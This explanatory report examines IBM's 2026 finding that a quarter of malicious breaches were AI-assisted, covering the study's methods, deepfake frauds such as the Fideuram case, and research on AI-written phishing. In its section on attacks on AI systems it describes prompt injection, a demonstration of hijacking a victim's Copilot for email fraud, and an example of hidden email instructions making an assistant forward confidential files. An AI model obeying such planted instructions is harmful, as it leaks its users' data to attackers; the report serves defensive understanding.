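# IBM's 2026 finding that a quarter of malicious data breaches involved AI-assisted attacks

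## What IBM reported and how the study was made

The *Cost of a Data Breach Report* is a yearly study of what organizations lose when confidential records leak. The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, interviews people at organizations that have had a breach. IBM pays for the work, analyses the results and publishes them. The twenty-first edition appeared on 29 July 2026. In that day's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), IBM reported that attackers had used artificial intelligence in one in four malicious breaches, a 56% increase over the year before. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, roughly $1 million more than the $4.99 million average for breaches of every kind.

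IBM released the finding on 29 July 2026, and Palmer (2026) reported it the same day in *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*. IBM's regional release, *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026), followed on 30 July. People often date the finding to August because news of it kept spreading that month. KnowBe4's *One-Quarter of Breaches Are Enabled by AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) covered it on 20 August, and IBM announced the Japanese edition on 26 August in *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026).

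The breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's release also discusses "frontier" models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but that part is based on a follow-up survey in May 2026 about companies' spending plans.

### The terms

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts at risk records containing personal information, financial or medical account details, or other secret or proprietary data. The records can be electronic or on paper, and the event counts as a breach even if nobody reads or misuses them. For example, a clerk causes a breach by mailing a customer list to the wrong address, as does an engineer who leaves a database open to the internet.

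A malicious breach is one that an outsider or employee caused on purpose. IBM attributes the rest to human error or IT failure. Hemenway (2026), in *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average*, reports that 55% of the breaches in the 2026 study were malicious, so IBM's "one in four" applies only to that 55%.

Most of the AI involved is generative AI, which is software that is trained on large collections of text, images, sound or code and produces new material of the same kind on request. Attackers can use it to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up access or information. Phishing by voice is called vishing, and phishing by text message is called smishing. Generative AI can also produce a deepfake, a synthetic voice, video or image that passes for a real person. It can also help write malware, which is software made to do harm on the machine where it runs,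 for instance by stealing passwords. Ransomware is malware that locks the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, often while also threatening to publish copies.

A single breach can involve several of these attack types. For example, if a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade the help desk to reset an executive's password, then logs in and installs ransomware, the breach involves vishing, a deepfake and ransomware.

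IBM uses "AI-enabled", "AI-driven" and "AI-generated" interchangeably for malicious breaches in which the attacker used AI. "AI-assisted" covers all three terms. These breaches are distinct from attacks on AI systems, which target the victim's own AI model or application, whatever tools the attacker used. More than 20% of the organizations in the 2026 study reported a breach involving an attack on an AI system.

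AI-assisted breaches are easy to confuse with model inversion attacks, in which someone reconstructs confidential training data from a model's answers, partly because both cost about $6 million on average. The "6M" in large type on the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is the average cost of a model inversion attack. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the more exact figure of $6.07 million. AI-assisted breaches cost an average of $6.04 million, according to Abnormal AI's *IBM Reports $6M Cost per AI-Driven Breach as AI Industrializes Human-Centric Attacks* (2026).

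### Who did the research and who paid for it

Larry Ponemon and Susan Jayson founded the Ponemon Institute in 2002. The institute calls its research independent and says in *Why We Are Unique* that organizations engage it for studies that "support their thought leadership and marketing objectives." In the 2025 edition, IBM described the key findings as its own analysis of data that Ponemon had independently compiled. The independence therefore covers the data collection, while IBM does the analysis and writes the headlines.

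IBM also sells security products and services of the kind the report recommends. On its report page, IBM advises companies to secure the identities of AI agents, protect the data their AI systems use, and move to encryption that would withstand a quantum computer. Its article on AI-powered adversaries ends with links to IBM Guardium, a data-security product, and to IBM's security services. In the press release, soon after introducing the AI-assisted attacks, IBM reported that companies using AI and automation in their security operations cut breach costs by almost $2 million.

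IBM's explanations deserve less credit than its counts, because a fall and a rise in breach costs both ended up as reasons to buy AI security tools. In the 2025 edition, the global average cost of a breach had fallen 9%, to $4.44 million, and IBM credited faster containment by "AI-powered defenses". In 2026 the average rose 12%, and IBM offered the rise as evidence that AI is speeding up attacks. Both accounts could be true, since attackers and defenders can each gain from the same technology.

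The same caution applies to many of the firms that repeated the results. KnowBe4 sells anti-phishing training. Abnormal AI, which published the exact $6.04 million figure, sells email security and ends its article by inviting readers to request a demonstration.

### Twenty-one editions, two of them with AI attacks

The Ponemon Institute has run the study since 2005. IBM has written that it has worked with the institute on the report "for the past 21 years", but the early editions contradict this. PGP Corporation, an encryption company, sponsored the *Fourth Annual US Cost of Data Breach Study* (2009). Symantec, best known for antivirus software, sponsored the seventh edition, the *2011 Cost of Data Breach Study* (2012). IBM was the sponsor by the ninth edition, released in June 2014. All three companies sold security products, so the study's sponsors had a commercial interest in the subject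 before IBM became involved.

The threats have changed a good deal over that time. According to IBM's 2025 edition, lost or stolen devices such as laptops and thumb drives caused 45% of breaches two decades ago, and only 10% came from "hacked electronic systems". Ransomware began to surge in 2020. Ponemon first counted AI-assisted attacks in 2025, when it found them in 16% of breaches. The 56% increase is therefore based on only two measurements.

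### The 602 organizations

For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied 602 organizations in 17 industries and 16 countries and regions. Hemenway says more than 3,550 security and business leaders were interviewed, or about six per organization. IBM described the procedure in detail in the 2025 edition, and the outline it has published for 2026 matches that description.

Ponemon recruits organizations that have suffered a breach and interviews people there who know about the incident and what it cost to resolve. In 2025, the interviewees included chief executives, heads of finance, IT staff, and risk and security specialists. Each organization counts as one case, however many people Ponemon interviews there. Ponemon does not record the organizations' identities, which probably makes people more willing to talk, but outsiders therefore can't compare a case with court filings or a regulator's findings.

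Ponemon studies a new set of organizations each year and matches them to earlier ones by industry, head count, geography and size of breach. A change between editions is therefore a difference between two groups of companies. IBM acknowledged in 2025 that the sampling methods "weren't scientific" enough to allow margins of error.

Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2026 study ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so the study excludes the thefts of millions of records that make the news.

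Some industries make up only a small part of the sample. Healthcare, which IBM ranks as the costliest industry for breaches, supplied 2% of the 600 organizations in the 2025 study, or about a dozen. The financial, industrial, services and technology sectors together supplied 47%.

### What a study of breached organizations can show

The study included only organizations that had had a breach. It can describe how breaches began, how long they lasted and what they cost, but not how likely an organization is to have one. Estimating that would require knowing how many comparable organizations had no breach that year.

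The study also can't show how often AI-assisted attacks fail, because it covers only organizations that were breached. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers with AI target 1,000 organizations and breach 150 of them, while attackers without AI breach another 450. AI-assisted attacks then account for a quarter of the 600 malicious breaches and have a success rate of 15%. If the attackers with AI had targeted 100,000 organizations and still breached only 150, their success rate would have been 0.15%, but the study would still have reported a quarter.

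IBM's release goes past this limit in at least one place, under a heading about critical infrastructure facing "higher AI-driven risk". There IBM reported that 62% of the AI-driven attacks in the study targeted critical infrastructure sectors, with finance and energy most affected. But that percentage depends heavily on how many such organizations Ponemon recruited, and the release does not define critical infrastructure or give its share of the sample.

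The 2025 industry breakdown allows a rough check if the 2026 sample has a similar make-up. Financial, energy, public-sector, communications, transportation and healthcare organizations made up 42% of the 2025 sample. Adding industrial and technology companies, which broader definitions of critical infrastructure at least partly include, raises the share to 64%. Under the narrower definition, 62% of attacks would be well above the sample share, but under the broader one it is about what one would expect if attackers using AI had no preference among industries.

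### Three open questions

Several publications changed the headline's meaning when they restated it. Security Management gave $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's figure, which was $4.44 million. KnowBe4 dropped the word "malicious", which turns a quarter of malicious breaches into a quarter of all breaches. IBM's own offices also varied the wording. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) states that "more than one in four organisations globally" reported AI-generated attacks. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, also refers to organizations and does not mention malicious breaches.

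To judge the claim, readers need to know what Ponemon counted as an AI-assisted breach and how the people it interviewed could tell that an attacker had used AI. They also need to know which group of breaches the quarter is a share of, and whether the 56% growth refers to the same group. For the cost, they need to know what the $6 million includes, and whether the extra million comes from the attackers' use of AI or from other differences between the victims.

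## What counts as an AI-assisted breach, and how a victim can tell

In an AI-assisted breach, AI is one of the attacker's tools. IBM publishes separate figures for attacks that target AI systems and for incidents involving shadow AI, which is AI that employees use without their employer's approval. The three figures are easy to mix up, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) distinguishes them in its summary of IBM's 2026 report.

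### Attacks on AI systems and shadow AI

In the 2026 study, 21% of breaches involved an attack on an AI system, up from 13% in 2025, according to Baker Donelson. The most expensive kind was model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Prompt injection was second, at $5.89 million on average. In this attack, the attacker puts instructions into something an AI application will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the application follows them.

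Many of these attacks began with ordinary security gaps. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised software connected to the AI and mistakes in cloud settings (IBM, 2026). Such software includes plug-ins and APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. A cloud mistake might be a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open. An attacker who gets in through one of these gaps may not need to use AI or know much about it.

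Of the organizations that had such a breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a model and its data. Security Management reports that only 40% of all organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, these figures imply that about half of the organizations that had no attack on their AI also lacked controls. That is still far below 92%, but some of the gap could be hindsight, since people who have just had a breach are more likely to call their controls inadequate.

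Shadow AI incidents, which don't require an attacker, rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot puts confidential data at risk, and IBM would presumably attribute that to human error. According to Baker Donelson, nearly half of the shadow AI incidents involved data loss or compromise, and more than one in five organizations reported paying a regulatory fine.

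An organization finds shadow AI only if it looks for it, and IBM noted in 2025 that many don't. More searching could therefore explain part of the rise, though this is less likely because the share of organizations without policies for managing AI or detecting shadow AI also grew, from 63% to 68%.

A single breach can fall under all three headings. Suppose an employee connects an unapproved AI assistant to a work mailbox. An attacker asks a chatbot to write an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads the email and forwards confidential files. The attacker used AI, the target was an AI system, and the employer had not approved the assistant. Adding the three percentages would count this breach three times.

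Other cases are hard to classify. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes a demonstration by Barracuda, an email-security company. It showed how an attacker who has taken over an employee's account could use the victim's AI email assistant, Microsoft Copilot, to carry out business email compromise. In this type of fraud, the attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Because the attacker is using the victim's own AI, one interviewee might report this as an AI-assisted breach and another as an attack on an AI system.

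IBM defines an "AI-related breach" as an attack on AI models or applications, but ITPro's *One-in-five breaches are now AI-related, IBM warns* (2026) uses the term for attacks generated with AI, which 22% of British organizations reported. Because that figure is close to the worldwide 21% for attacks on AI systems, readers can't tell from the numbers that the meaning has changed.

### How much AI is enough

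The phrase "the attacker used AI" still covers a wide range. IBM could count a breach as AI-assisted if the attacker used AI at any point, only if AI materially helped, or only if the breach would not have happened without it. The choice matters in ordinary cases:

| Case | AI used at any point? | AI materially helped? | Breach impossible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot corrected the grammar of a phishing email | Yes | Only if the errors would have given it away | Rarely |
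| A cloned voice won a password reset | Yes | Yes, if the help desk relied on the voice | Sometimes |
| A coding assistant wrote part of the malware | Yes | Depends on which part | Rarely, unless the attacker couldn't program |
| AI found a software flaw, and a person exploited it by hand | Yes | Yes | Often, if nobody else had found the flaw |

A chatbot materially helps a phishing attacker when it researches the victim, but often doesn't when it only corrects the grammar of a generic message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested phishing emails on 7,700 participants. For some of the emails, software searched the web for personal information about the recipient and an AI model wrote a message around it. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or an AI model had written the generic ones, so the advantage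 came from the personal details and not from AI writing by itself.

It is harder to say whether an attack needed AI, because the answer may differ between a single email and a whole campaign. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated AI emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails written by human experts. By that measure, a skilled attacker could have succeeded without AI. But experts have limited time, and the researchers calculated that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Without AI, a given victim might never have received a tailored email.

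The cloned voice raises a similar problem, because people have talked their way past help desks for decades. A confident stranger might do just as well as a clone if the employee who resets the password has never heard the executive speak, but the clone could be the reason the attack works if the employee knows the executive's voice.

With malware, it is hard to judge how much AI helped the attacker, because criminals could already buy or copy malicious programs before coding assistants existed. An assistant might have written a routine that reads a settings file, or the part that hides the program from antivirus software. Even with the whole program, an investigator usually can't tell how long the attacker would have needed to write it without AI.

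The breaches most likely to have needed AI are those that exploit a flaw AI found. In IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs* (2026), Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks at IBM's X-Force security team, said the tactic that stood out was using AI to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Fussell called this probably the most impactful use of AI at the moment. But if a person then exploits the flaw by hand, the victim sees an ordinary break-in.

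IBM's wording mostly fits the loosest threshold, under which any use of AI counts. In the 2025 edition, IBM described breaches that "involved attackers using AI" and, in a chart of costs, breaches where AI "was involved in the execution" of the incident. Neither phrase requires that AI made much difference, though the second might exclude AI that the attacker used only to prepare, for instance to find a flaw weeks earlier.

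The labels in IBM's 2026 releases do little to clarify what counts as an AI-assisted breach. Taken literally, "AI-enabled" means AI made the breach possible, and "AI-generated" means AI produced the attack. But IBM describes 26% of malicious breaches in India as "AI-generated" in *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), and the same share in Benelux as "enabled by AI" in its release for that region. Ponemon probably didn't apply a stricter test in one region than in the other.

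Two journalists' summaries also suggest a loose test based on what victims reported. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, writes that organizations with a malicious attack "reported it involved AI". In FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), they "reported that it was AI-driven". No published definition settles what counts as an AI-driven attack. In the 2025 edition, IBM defined a data breach and a compromised record but did not define this term.

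If any use of AI counts, the share of breaches classed as AI-assisted will keep rising as AI becomes ordinary office software, whether or not it makes attacks worse. Similarly, an accurate count of burglaries in which the burglar carried a smartphone would have risen steeply after 2007, but it would have explained little about why burglaries succeed.

### What the attacker leaves behind

Whatever the threshold, someone at the victim organization had to know that the attacker used AI, and not all of Ponemon's interviewees are security specialists. IBM's account of the method in the 2025 edition describes interviews and cost estimates but does not mention Ponemon examining emails, recordings or code. The accuracy of the answers therefore depends on each victim's own investigation.

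Those investigations often start late. Organizations in the 2025 study took an average of 181 days to identify a breach, and by then some of the recordings and computer logs may be gone. How the attacker used AI also affects how much evidence remains.

When an attacker fakes a voice on an unrecorded phone call, the main evidence is usually an employee's memory that the caller sounded like the boss. The real executive can confirm never having made the call, which proves that somebody impersonated them. But a good human mimic could also have fooled the employee, as could a less convincing one if the line was bad and the employee was in a hurry. If the call was recorded, a specialist can look for signs of synthetic speech, although phone lines remove much of the detail in a voice. The difficulty of identifying a fake voice matters for IBM's headline finding because deepfake impersonation made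 up 45% of the AI-assisted attacks in the 2026 study.

The text of an email survives in full, but it rarely proves who or what wrote it. *How ChatGPT upended email*, by the email-security company Mimecast, lists signs of AI writing that the company found in malicious messages, such as "delves into the intricacies of", heavy use of bullet points and long dashes. For one fraudulent email, the only sign it lists is the greeting "Hello!" Many people write that way, and an attacker can tell a chatbot to avoid the best-known signs.

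Code can provide better evidence of AI use. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* recounts a campaign against American organizations that Microsoft detected in August 2025. The attackers had hidden malicious code in image files. Microsoft's AI security tool identified five kinds of evidence that a language model had written the code, including an overly elaborate structure and long descriptive names that ended in random characters.

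KnowBe4's *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes an even clearer case. The code of a phishing page contained comments in Chinese that explained how the page avoided detection. One comment included the phrase "Zero False Positive Level", which KnowBe4 thought the model had repeated from the attacker's instructions. Another, in English, gave the Telegram address to which the page sent stolen data.

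Such signs are useful mainly when the code reaches the victim as readable text, as the scripts on a web page do. Converting source code into a finished program removes the comments and often the descriptive names. A careful attacker can also delete them. And an attacker might have copied the code from a legitimate developer who used AI to write it.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. If an attacker uses one inside a network, the victim's logs may show commands arriving faster than anyone could type them. Ordinary scripts are just as fast, so speed alone is weak evidence of an agent. Stronger evidence is that each command responds sensibly to the result of the last, although a skilled person with good scripts can produce a similar record. The company that runs the AI model has much better evidence because it can see the attacker's requests, but victims don't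 normally have access to those records. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company has them.

Many other uses leave no trace with the victim. An attacker can ask a chatbot to pick out promising targets, explain an unfamiliar system, fix a faulty script or sort through stolen files. Fussell separates visible uses of AI, such as deepfakes and AI-written malware, from hidden ones, in which AI is "sitting sidesaddle with an attacker". Fussell considers finding flaws the most impactful use, and it is normally hidden. IBM's data may therefore reflect how visible each use of AI is as much as how common it is.

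### Measuring AI text across many emails

A victim usually can't prove that AI wrote a particular email, but researchers can estimate how much AI text a large collection contains. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, using hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda's systems had caught. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda itself.

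The researchers could not know for certain whether a person or an AI had written each email. But people almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers counted any of those that a detector labelled as AI-written as a mistake. The share of these earlier emails that a detector mislabelled was its false positive rate. The researchers also generated emails with AI models to check how well the detectors recognized AI text. They then ran three detection methods on the whole collection.

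All three methods showed a steady increase after ChatGPT's release. The researchers took their main estimates from the method least likely to mistake human writing for AI writing. By April 2025, AI had generated at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise messages. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that business email compromise involves precision, because it typically targets a senior person with a request for money. Spam goes out in bulk, so it benefits more from automation.

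These are minimum estimates because a detector set to avoid false alarms misses some AI text. To illustrate with invented error rates, if AI wrote 200 of 1,000 emails, a detector that catches 65% of AI text would flag 130 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 800 human emails, it would flag 8 more. The total would be 138 emails, or about 14%, when the true share is 20%.

The researchers' calibration also could not catch some errors. People who read AI text every day may start to write like it, and a false positive rate from 2022 would then be too low for 2025. The collection also contained only emails that Barracuda had detected. If AI helps messages get past filters, the most successful AI-written emails are missing from the collection.

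The threshold problem also applies here. Barracuda describes the 14% as attacks "generated by AI", while *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes them as attacks that "showed signs of AI use". The second description is safer because the researchers found that attackers used AI largely to polish their wording and produce many versions of the same message. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors but conveyed about as much urgency as the human ones, so many of them were probably human scams reworded with AI.

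*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites a far higher estimate from a 2025 KnowBe4 report, that attackers had used AI in 82% of phishing emails. The figures cover different types of email, so 82% does not directly contradict 14% or 51%. But the Columbia and Barracuda figures deserve more weight because the researchers explained how they estimated their detectors' errors.

None of these percentages can confirm IBM's, because Hao and colleagues counted emails that Barracuda had caught, while Ponemon counted breaches that had happened. The 14% is close to the 16% of breaches that IBM called AI-driven in 2025, but the two aren't comparable because IBM's figure included deepfakes and other attacks that need no email.

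Only the phishing figures allow a rough check of victims' reports. In the 2025 edition, 37% of the AI-driven attacks involved AI-generated phishing or similar messages, or about 6% of all breaches. Phishing of every kind started 16% of breaches. If all the AI-written messages belonged to breaches that started with phishing, AI was involved in roughly 37% of those breaches. That is between the 14% for targeted fraud and the 51% for spam, so the victims' reports are at least plausible, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong check.

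Detection is also likely to get harder. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) says that recognizing text from an unknown model "remains largely unsolved". Sublime Security quotes a warning that reliable detection "may be fundamentally impossible" as AI writing becomes more like human writing. Attackers now have much better models than they had in April 2025, so a similar study today would probably miss more.

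### Why the count could be too low or too high

Attackers can use AI in ways that victims can't see, which is a strong reason to think victims report too few AI-assisted breaches. If an attacker used a chatbot only to plan the break-in, even an honest and well-informed interviewee would say there was no sign of AI.

Some interviewees in IBM's studies were unsure even about their own systems. In the 2025 study, 8% of organizations were unsure whether their breach involved an attack on their AI, and 11% were unsure whether they had had a shadow AI incident. In 2026, 10% didn't know whether their sensitive data was encrypted. I would expect more people to be unsure about an attacker's tools, but the 2025 edition gave no "unsure" share for AI-driven attacks. If Ponemon counted unsure answers as "no", the 16% was probably too low. If interviewees had to choose between yes and no, some of them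 were guessing.

Victims could also attribute too many breaches to AI, because a company looks less careless if it was fooled by a perfect imitation of its chief executive than if its help desk resets passwords for anyone who asks. Ponemon's promise of confidentiality reduces the incentive to mislead the interviewer, but interviewees may repeat the explanation their company settled on months earlier, when managers had to account for the breach to the board.

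News coverage can have a similar effect, even on people with no wish to save face. Someone who has read about cloned voices may remember an odd phone call differently. In the follow-up survey of May 2026, 78% of the 456 organizations that responded knew of recent reports about highly advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, after the last breaches in the study, so news of it may have come too late to influence the main interviews. The survey result does show that these organizations follow AI news closely.

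The interviewer's question may itself arouse suspicion. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a test of whether language models can recognize phishing. The models were more than twice as likely to identify phishing correctly when asked whether anything about an email could be suspicious as when asked what its purpose was, and they did not wrongly flag many more legitimate emails. The article compares this to the way people grow warier when asked about suspicious signs, but the test involved only AI models. If people respond the same way, asking them directly about AI would mostly bring out real cases they might otherwise have overlooked.

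Greater awareness could raise the reported share whether or not the new reports are correct. Suppose attackers used AI in 40% of malicious breaches in both years. If victims recognized 40% of those cases in the first year and 62.5% in the second, the reported share would rise from 16% to 25%, matching the 56% increase IBM announced, even though attackers' use of AI had not changed.

The reported increase could also understate the real one. If the share of malicious breaches involving AI rose from 32% to 75%, while the share of those that victims recognized fell from half to a third, the reported figure would again rise from 16% to 25%. Readers could begin to tell these possibilities apart if Ponemon asked each organization what evidence it had that the attacker used AI, and IBM published the answers.

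## How attackers use AI: impersonation, malware and phishing

Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-assisted attacks in the 2026 study, followed by AI-enabled malware at 19% and phishing at 17%, according to IBM's British release. In 2025, phishing was the most common, with deepfakes a close second.

| Type of AI-assisted attack | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake impersonation | 35% | 45% |
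| AI-generated phishing and other communication | 37% | 17% |
| AI-enabled malware | Not published | 19% |
| Remainder | 28% | 19% |

The last row comes from subtraction, which works only if each attack is counted under one type. That seems likely, because IBM's 2025 edition marked the charts that allowed several answers, and the chart of AI-driven attacks has no such mark. Any AI-enabled malware in 2025 would be part of that year's 28%, so the 19% for 2026 could be a rise or a fall.

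Baker Donelson puts phishing at 19% in 2026, the same as malware. This is probably a slip, since Abnormal AI also gives 17%.

### Did attackers really move from phishing to deepfakes?

These percentages are based on small numbers. Of the 602 organizations, 55% had a malicious breach, and a quarter of those breaches, or about 83, involved AI-assisted attacks. That makes roughly 37 breaches involving deepfakes, 16 involving malware and 14 involving phishing. Malware therefore leads phishing by about two breaches, and phishing's lead over deepfakes in 2025 was just as small.

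The fall in AI-generated phishing from 37% to 17% of AI-assisted breaches is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to believe that attackers really cut back on it. IBM reported that AI-assisted breaches grew by 56%, which would mean 156 in 2026 for every 100 in 2025. Deepfake breaches would then have doubled from 35 to 70, while breaches with AI-generated phishing would have dropped from 37 to 27. Yet Hao and colleagues found a steady rise in AI-written malicious email up to April 2025, and the tools have since become better and cheaper.

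Victims may have stopped mentioning AI in phishing emails because good writing no longer seems like evidence of it, whereas an employee who has heard the boss's cloned voice will remember it. The categories also overlap. A phone call in a cloned voice is both a deepfake and voice phishing, and IBM includes voice and text messages under phishing when it lists how breaches in India began. If interviewees classed more of these calls as deepfakes in 2026 than in 2025, the order of the categories would change without any change in the attacks.

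Some of the shift could still be real. Fraud filters screen email but not most phone calls, so attackers have a reason to call people as voice cloning improves.

### Impersonation

Voice-cloning software can copy a person's voice from a recording, such as a conference talk or a voicemail greeting. It can then read out any text in that voice, or convert the attacker's speech into it during a call. Before this software, an attacker had to be a good mimic or target someone who didn't know the voice. The attacker still has to find out who can move money or reset passwords, invent a reason for the request and keep the employee from checking it.

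An attacker who wants money might call the finance department posing as the chief executive. To gain access instead, the attacker might call the help desk posing as an employee who has lost a phone, and ask to log in from a new one. The help desk call is more likely to cause a data breach, because it can give the attacker access to the employee's mailbox and files.

Help desks were a common target in the 2026 study, with or without AI. Security Management reports that attackers used social engineering, such as impersonating help desk staff to deceive employees, in 13% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.23 million.

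A company can stop both versions, however good the voice clone is, by not treating a voice as proof of identity. Help desk staff can hang up and call the employee back on the number in the company's records, and an employee can do the same with a supposed technician.

A fake video meeting can be more persuasive than a voice call because several familiar people seem to confirm each other's identities. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction from someone posing as the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting with deepfakes of the financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $26 million. Arup later said that the attackers had not compromised its internal systems, so the attack, one of the best-known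 to use deepfakes, was probably not a data breach in IBM's sense.

### The chief executive and the lawyer

Two larger frauds came to light in the autumn of 2026. In both, a fake chief executive announced a confidential deal and a fake lawyer helped carry it out.

One victim was Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. On 23 February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from a man posing as Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) bases this account on a seizure decree by the Court of Milan. *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (Forbes Italia, 2026) reports that the message asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal that interested Intesa.

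The attackers also used AI to clone the voice of a well-known business lawyer, as il Giornale reported in *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Molesini believed the request and told the finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). About €95 million left the bank. Fideuram recovered part of it, but €36 million was still missing in September. Molesini has since resigned for personal reasons, according to il Giornale.

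AI played a limited part in this fraud. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) lists WhatsApp messages, emails and the cloned voice as the means of persuasion, and a person could have written the messages and emails without AI. The voice may have mattered because it seemed to come from a second, independent person. The attackers took money from the bank's own treasury, so IBM would count the case as a data breach only if they also put confidential records at risk.

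In the other case, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment on 5 November 2026 accusing three men of defrauding companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", though it is software that imitates voices and faces.

Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) summarizes the allegations. Between 2024 and 2026, the men and their accomplices allegedly posed as chief executives and asked company employees for help with a confidential transaction. On calls, they imitated the executive's voice or image. They then referred the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom they also impersonated, and one of the fake lawyers eventually ordered the wire transfer. The accomplices received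 the money in accounts in nine countries and converted it into cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors put the total losses at more than $129 million. They itemized the losses of six victims, which averaged about $5.3 million and ranged from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the other victims lost similar amounts, roughly 24 companies paid. The men targeted thousands, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, so even with good fakes their success rate may have been about 1% or less. This estimate is rough because the six may not be typical, but it gives a rare idea of how often such attacks fail, which IBM's study can't show.

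There is little public evidence about the AI. In their announcement, the prosecutors did not name the software or explain how the imitation worked. They described a handwritten script, headed "Lawyer Call", that one of the men allegedly used to impersonate British lawyers. It included lines meant to persuade employees not to talk to their colleagues. Impersonating a lawyer didn't require AI if the employee had never heard the real one speak, though a voice clone would have helped in impersonating the chief executive.

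Heaton (2026) argues in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that the fraud worked because a convincing voice was enough to authorize a payment, and that the second voice was meant to stop anyone from checking. Lawyers for one of the three men deny the charges, and as of late November no court had convicted any of the men on them. The alleged losses are again payments, so the case counts as a data breach only if records were also at risk.

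A company can block this kind of fraud by requiring a second person to confirm every large transfer through a known phone number. This is hardest when the person deceived is at the top of the company, as in the Fideuram case, where the finance department had little reason to question the chairman's orders. The rule therefore has to apply to senior leaders too.

These frauds show how deepfakes deceive people, but they are poor examples of the breaches behind IBM's 45%. The smallest breach in the 2026 study involved 2,590 compromised records, so a fraud that took only money would not have qualified. The deepfake attacks in the study must also have exposed data, perhaps after a password reset. Those cases are harder to find in the news because companies that announce a data breach often don't explain how the attacker got in.

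### Phishing

Attackers used to choose between sending one generic email to thousands of people and spending hours on a tailored email to a few. AI largely removes that choice because it can research and write a separate message for each recipient.

In the 2025 edition, IBM repeated an earlier estimate that generative AI had cut the time to write a convincing phishing email from 16 hours to five minutes. The estimate comes from a 2023 experiment, which is old by AI standards. IBM's security specialists, who typically needed 16 hours, competed against ChatGPT, which needed five prompts. When IBM sent both emails to employees of a healthcare company, 14% clicked on the human-written email and 11% on the AI-written one.

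AI has since caught up. In the more recent experiment described above, fully automated emails did as well as those of human experts.

Taken literally, the drop from 16 hours to five minutes means an attacker can write 192 emails in the time one used to take. This saves very little time on a generic message, because the attacker writes it once and sends it to everybody. It saves a lot of time only when each recipient gets a separate message, and the study of 7,700 participants also found that AI raised the number of clicks in that case.

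AI also lets an attacker who speaks only English write fluent Italian or Japanese and keep up a conversation if the victim replies. Clumsy grammar used to give many foreign attackers away, especially in languages that few of them spoke. Training employees to look for spelling mistakes is therefore becoming less useful.

Better-written phishing emails matter less if employees have no password to steal. In 2025, IBM recommended passkeys, login credentials that are stored on a phone or computer and work only on the genuine website. An employee who follows a link to a fake login page can't type in a passkey or send it to the attacker by mistake. But passkeys don't protect against an email that asks for a payment, and an attacker can try to get around them by calling the help desk, impersonating an employee and asking to register a new device.

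### Malware written with AI, and malware that consults it

The label "AI-enabled malware" could cover two different things. An attacker can use AI to write malware that then runs like any other program, or the malware can send prompts to an AI model while running on the victim's computer.

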